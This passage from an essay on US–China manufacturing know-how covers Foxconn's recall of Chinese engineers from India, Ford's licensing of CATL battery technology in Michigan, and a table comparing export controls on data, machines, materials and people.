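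China may also have tried to keep its engineers at home. More than 300 Chinese engineers and technicians left Foxconn's iPhone factories in India in the summer of 2025, according to *Foxconn's Chinese engineers called back, disrupting Apple's India expansion* (Shukla, 2025). In August Foxconn recalled about 300 more from a plant in Tamil Nadu that made metal cases and display modules for older iPhones. Phartiyal and Wu reported for Bloomberg that nobody had given a clear reason for the second recall. But Chinese officials had earlier verbally encouraged local governments and regulators to curb transfers of technology and equipment to India and Southeast Asia. China had also tried to keep some production machines out of India by classing them as military technology, according to Heise's *iPhone production in India*.

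If Beijing did order the recalls, they achieved little in the short run. Foxconn flew in Taiwanese engineers to replace the Chinese ones, and Apple made all four iPhone 17 models in India before they went on sale, which it had never done with a new range. It could import more displays and buy cases from Indian suppliers. Indian factories had been making iPhones for years, and a country just starting might have suffered more from losing 600 experienced people. The recalls also gave Indian suppliers a chance to win business that a factory with Chinese staff would otherwise have kept.

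### Ford pays CATL to teach it

Ford's battery plant in Marshall, Michigan, is an example of process knowledge moving from the manufacturer to the leader. Ford owns and runs the plant, but it pays to make LFP cells with technology from CATL, the world's largest battery maker. Researchers in the United States developed the chemistry, and Chinese companies did most of the work of mass-producing it.

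CATL calls such deals "licence, royalty and service". Ford pays for the technology and for help from CATL's engineers, while CATL doesn't have to invest in the factory. CATL said in 2024 that it had discussed similar deals with about a dozen carmakers. In Marshall, its engineers help to adjust the machines and train workers, but only in the half of the building where cells are made. In the other half, behind a wall, workers assemble the cells into packs of Ford's own design. Finished cells pass through the wall on a conveyor belt, and there is no door for people, according to a *Detroit News* report cited by Huxiu, a Chinese business site. CATL can therefore teach Ford without learning much about Ford's packs.

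Ford needed the engineers because faults are expensive to discover late. A cell takes about six and a half days to make, including five days in an ageing test that reveals hidden defects. At full speed the line makes 40 cells a minute, so if a fault early in the process shows up only in the ageing test, the plant could have made more than a quarter of a million faulty cells by then. Someone who has seen the fault before can save a great deal of money. Ford (2026) distinguishes making one good cell from making good cells consistently in volume.

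Even with this help, Ford needed more than three years to get from the 2023 agreement to the start of production in October 2026. The truck that will use the cells isn't due until late 2027. Some of the delay came from Ford cutting its plans when electric cars sold worse than it had hoped, not from a lack of know-how. The plant's planned capacity is now half the original maximum, according to TechSpot's *Ford is using Chinese battery tech to build a cheaper EV pickup* (2026). In 2025 a Ford executive, Lisa Drake, guessed that the company would have needed a decade to develop the technology on its own. Executives tend to speak well of their own deals, but if she was roughly right, the licence saved more than half that time.

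CATL's risk is that Ford will learn enough to stop paying for its technology. Ford is already applying what it learned in Michigan to a Kentucky business that will make large batteries for the power grid, and it is researching another battery chemistry of its own. CATL's main protection is to keep improving, and it should have something better to license by the time Ford has mastered the current technology. Energy Connects' *Why Ford Is Expanding a Partnership With Top Chinese Battery Maker* (2025) quotes the political scientist Bentley Allan, who notes that the licensed technology isn't CATL's most advanced.

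The United States has made such deals harder for other companies. American battery makers can claim a tax credit of $35 per kilowatt-hour of cells, which would be worth about $700 million a year to Ford if the plant ran at full capacity. A 2025 law limits the credit for companies that license Chinese technology. Ford expects to qualify because it signed its agreement before the law, which exempts it from the main limit. A competitor that signed the same agreement today would probably lose the credit. In September 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wrote to Ford that his agency was "deeply alarmed" by the company's reliance on CATL's technology.

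This policy is odd for a leader that lacks factory knowledge. It keeps some American money away from Chinese companies and reduces the risk of depending on them. But it discourages American companies from learning a process in which China is years ahead, just as China is making that process harder to obtain.

### What each control stops

| Control | What it stops | What can still get through | Cost to the side that imposes it |
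|---|---|---|---|
| American rules on technical data | Files and expert advice | Stolen files, reverse engineering | Lost licence fees, more trouble hiring foreign engineers |
| American limits on chip-design software | New software and support | Finished designs, Chinese software | Lost sales, stronger Chinese competitors |
| American limits on AI access | An AI's further help | Answers already given, other countries' AI | Lost revenue and trust abroad |
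| Export limits on lithography machines | Machines | Chips made on older machines | Lost sales, a Chinese effort to build replacements |
| Chinese limits on battery and rare-earth technology | Know-how and training | Finished batteries, knowledge already taught | Lost fees and fewer deals like Ford's |
| Recalls of Chinese engineers | People | Machines, drawings, engineers from elsewhere | Business that moves to local suppliers |
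| Chinese limits on rare earths and magnets | Materials | Stockpiles, supplies from other countries | Lost sales, new mines and refineries abroad |

Controls work fastest on things a factory uses up every day. A robot maker that runs out of magnets has to stop its production line, and one that loses its AI service has to find another. A country that can't obtain process knowledge can keep making its current products, but it falls further behind each year.

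Escaping the manufacturer's control over materials might be slow and expensive. Semafor cites an estimate by the investment bank William Blair that breaking China's rare-earth monopoly would take $360–450 billion of investment worldwide by 2030. That is about 12–16% of the value American factories add in a year, so the leader and its allies could afford it, but new refineries would take years to build. China also has something to lose. Goujon and colleagues argue that its strength in devices depends on access to foreign markets, and that other countries could respond by buying from each other.

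Very fast growth would make a trade war easier to bear. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader's economy would return to that level in about 19 months if it then doubled every year, or in under seven weeks if it doubled every month. Either recovery would require the economy to keep doubling without imports. Without magnets, the leader couldn't build the robots that this growth depends on, so it would need its own supply before trade ended.
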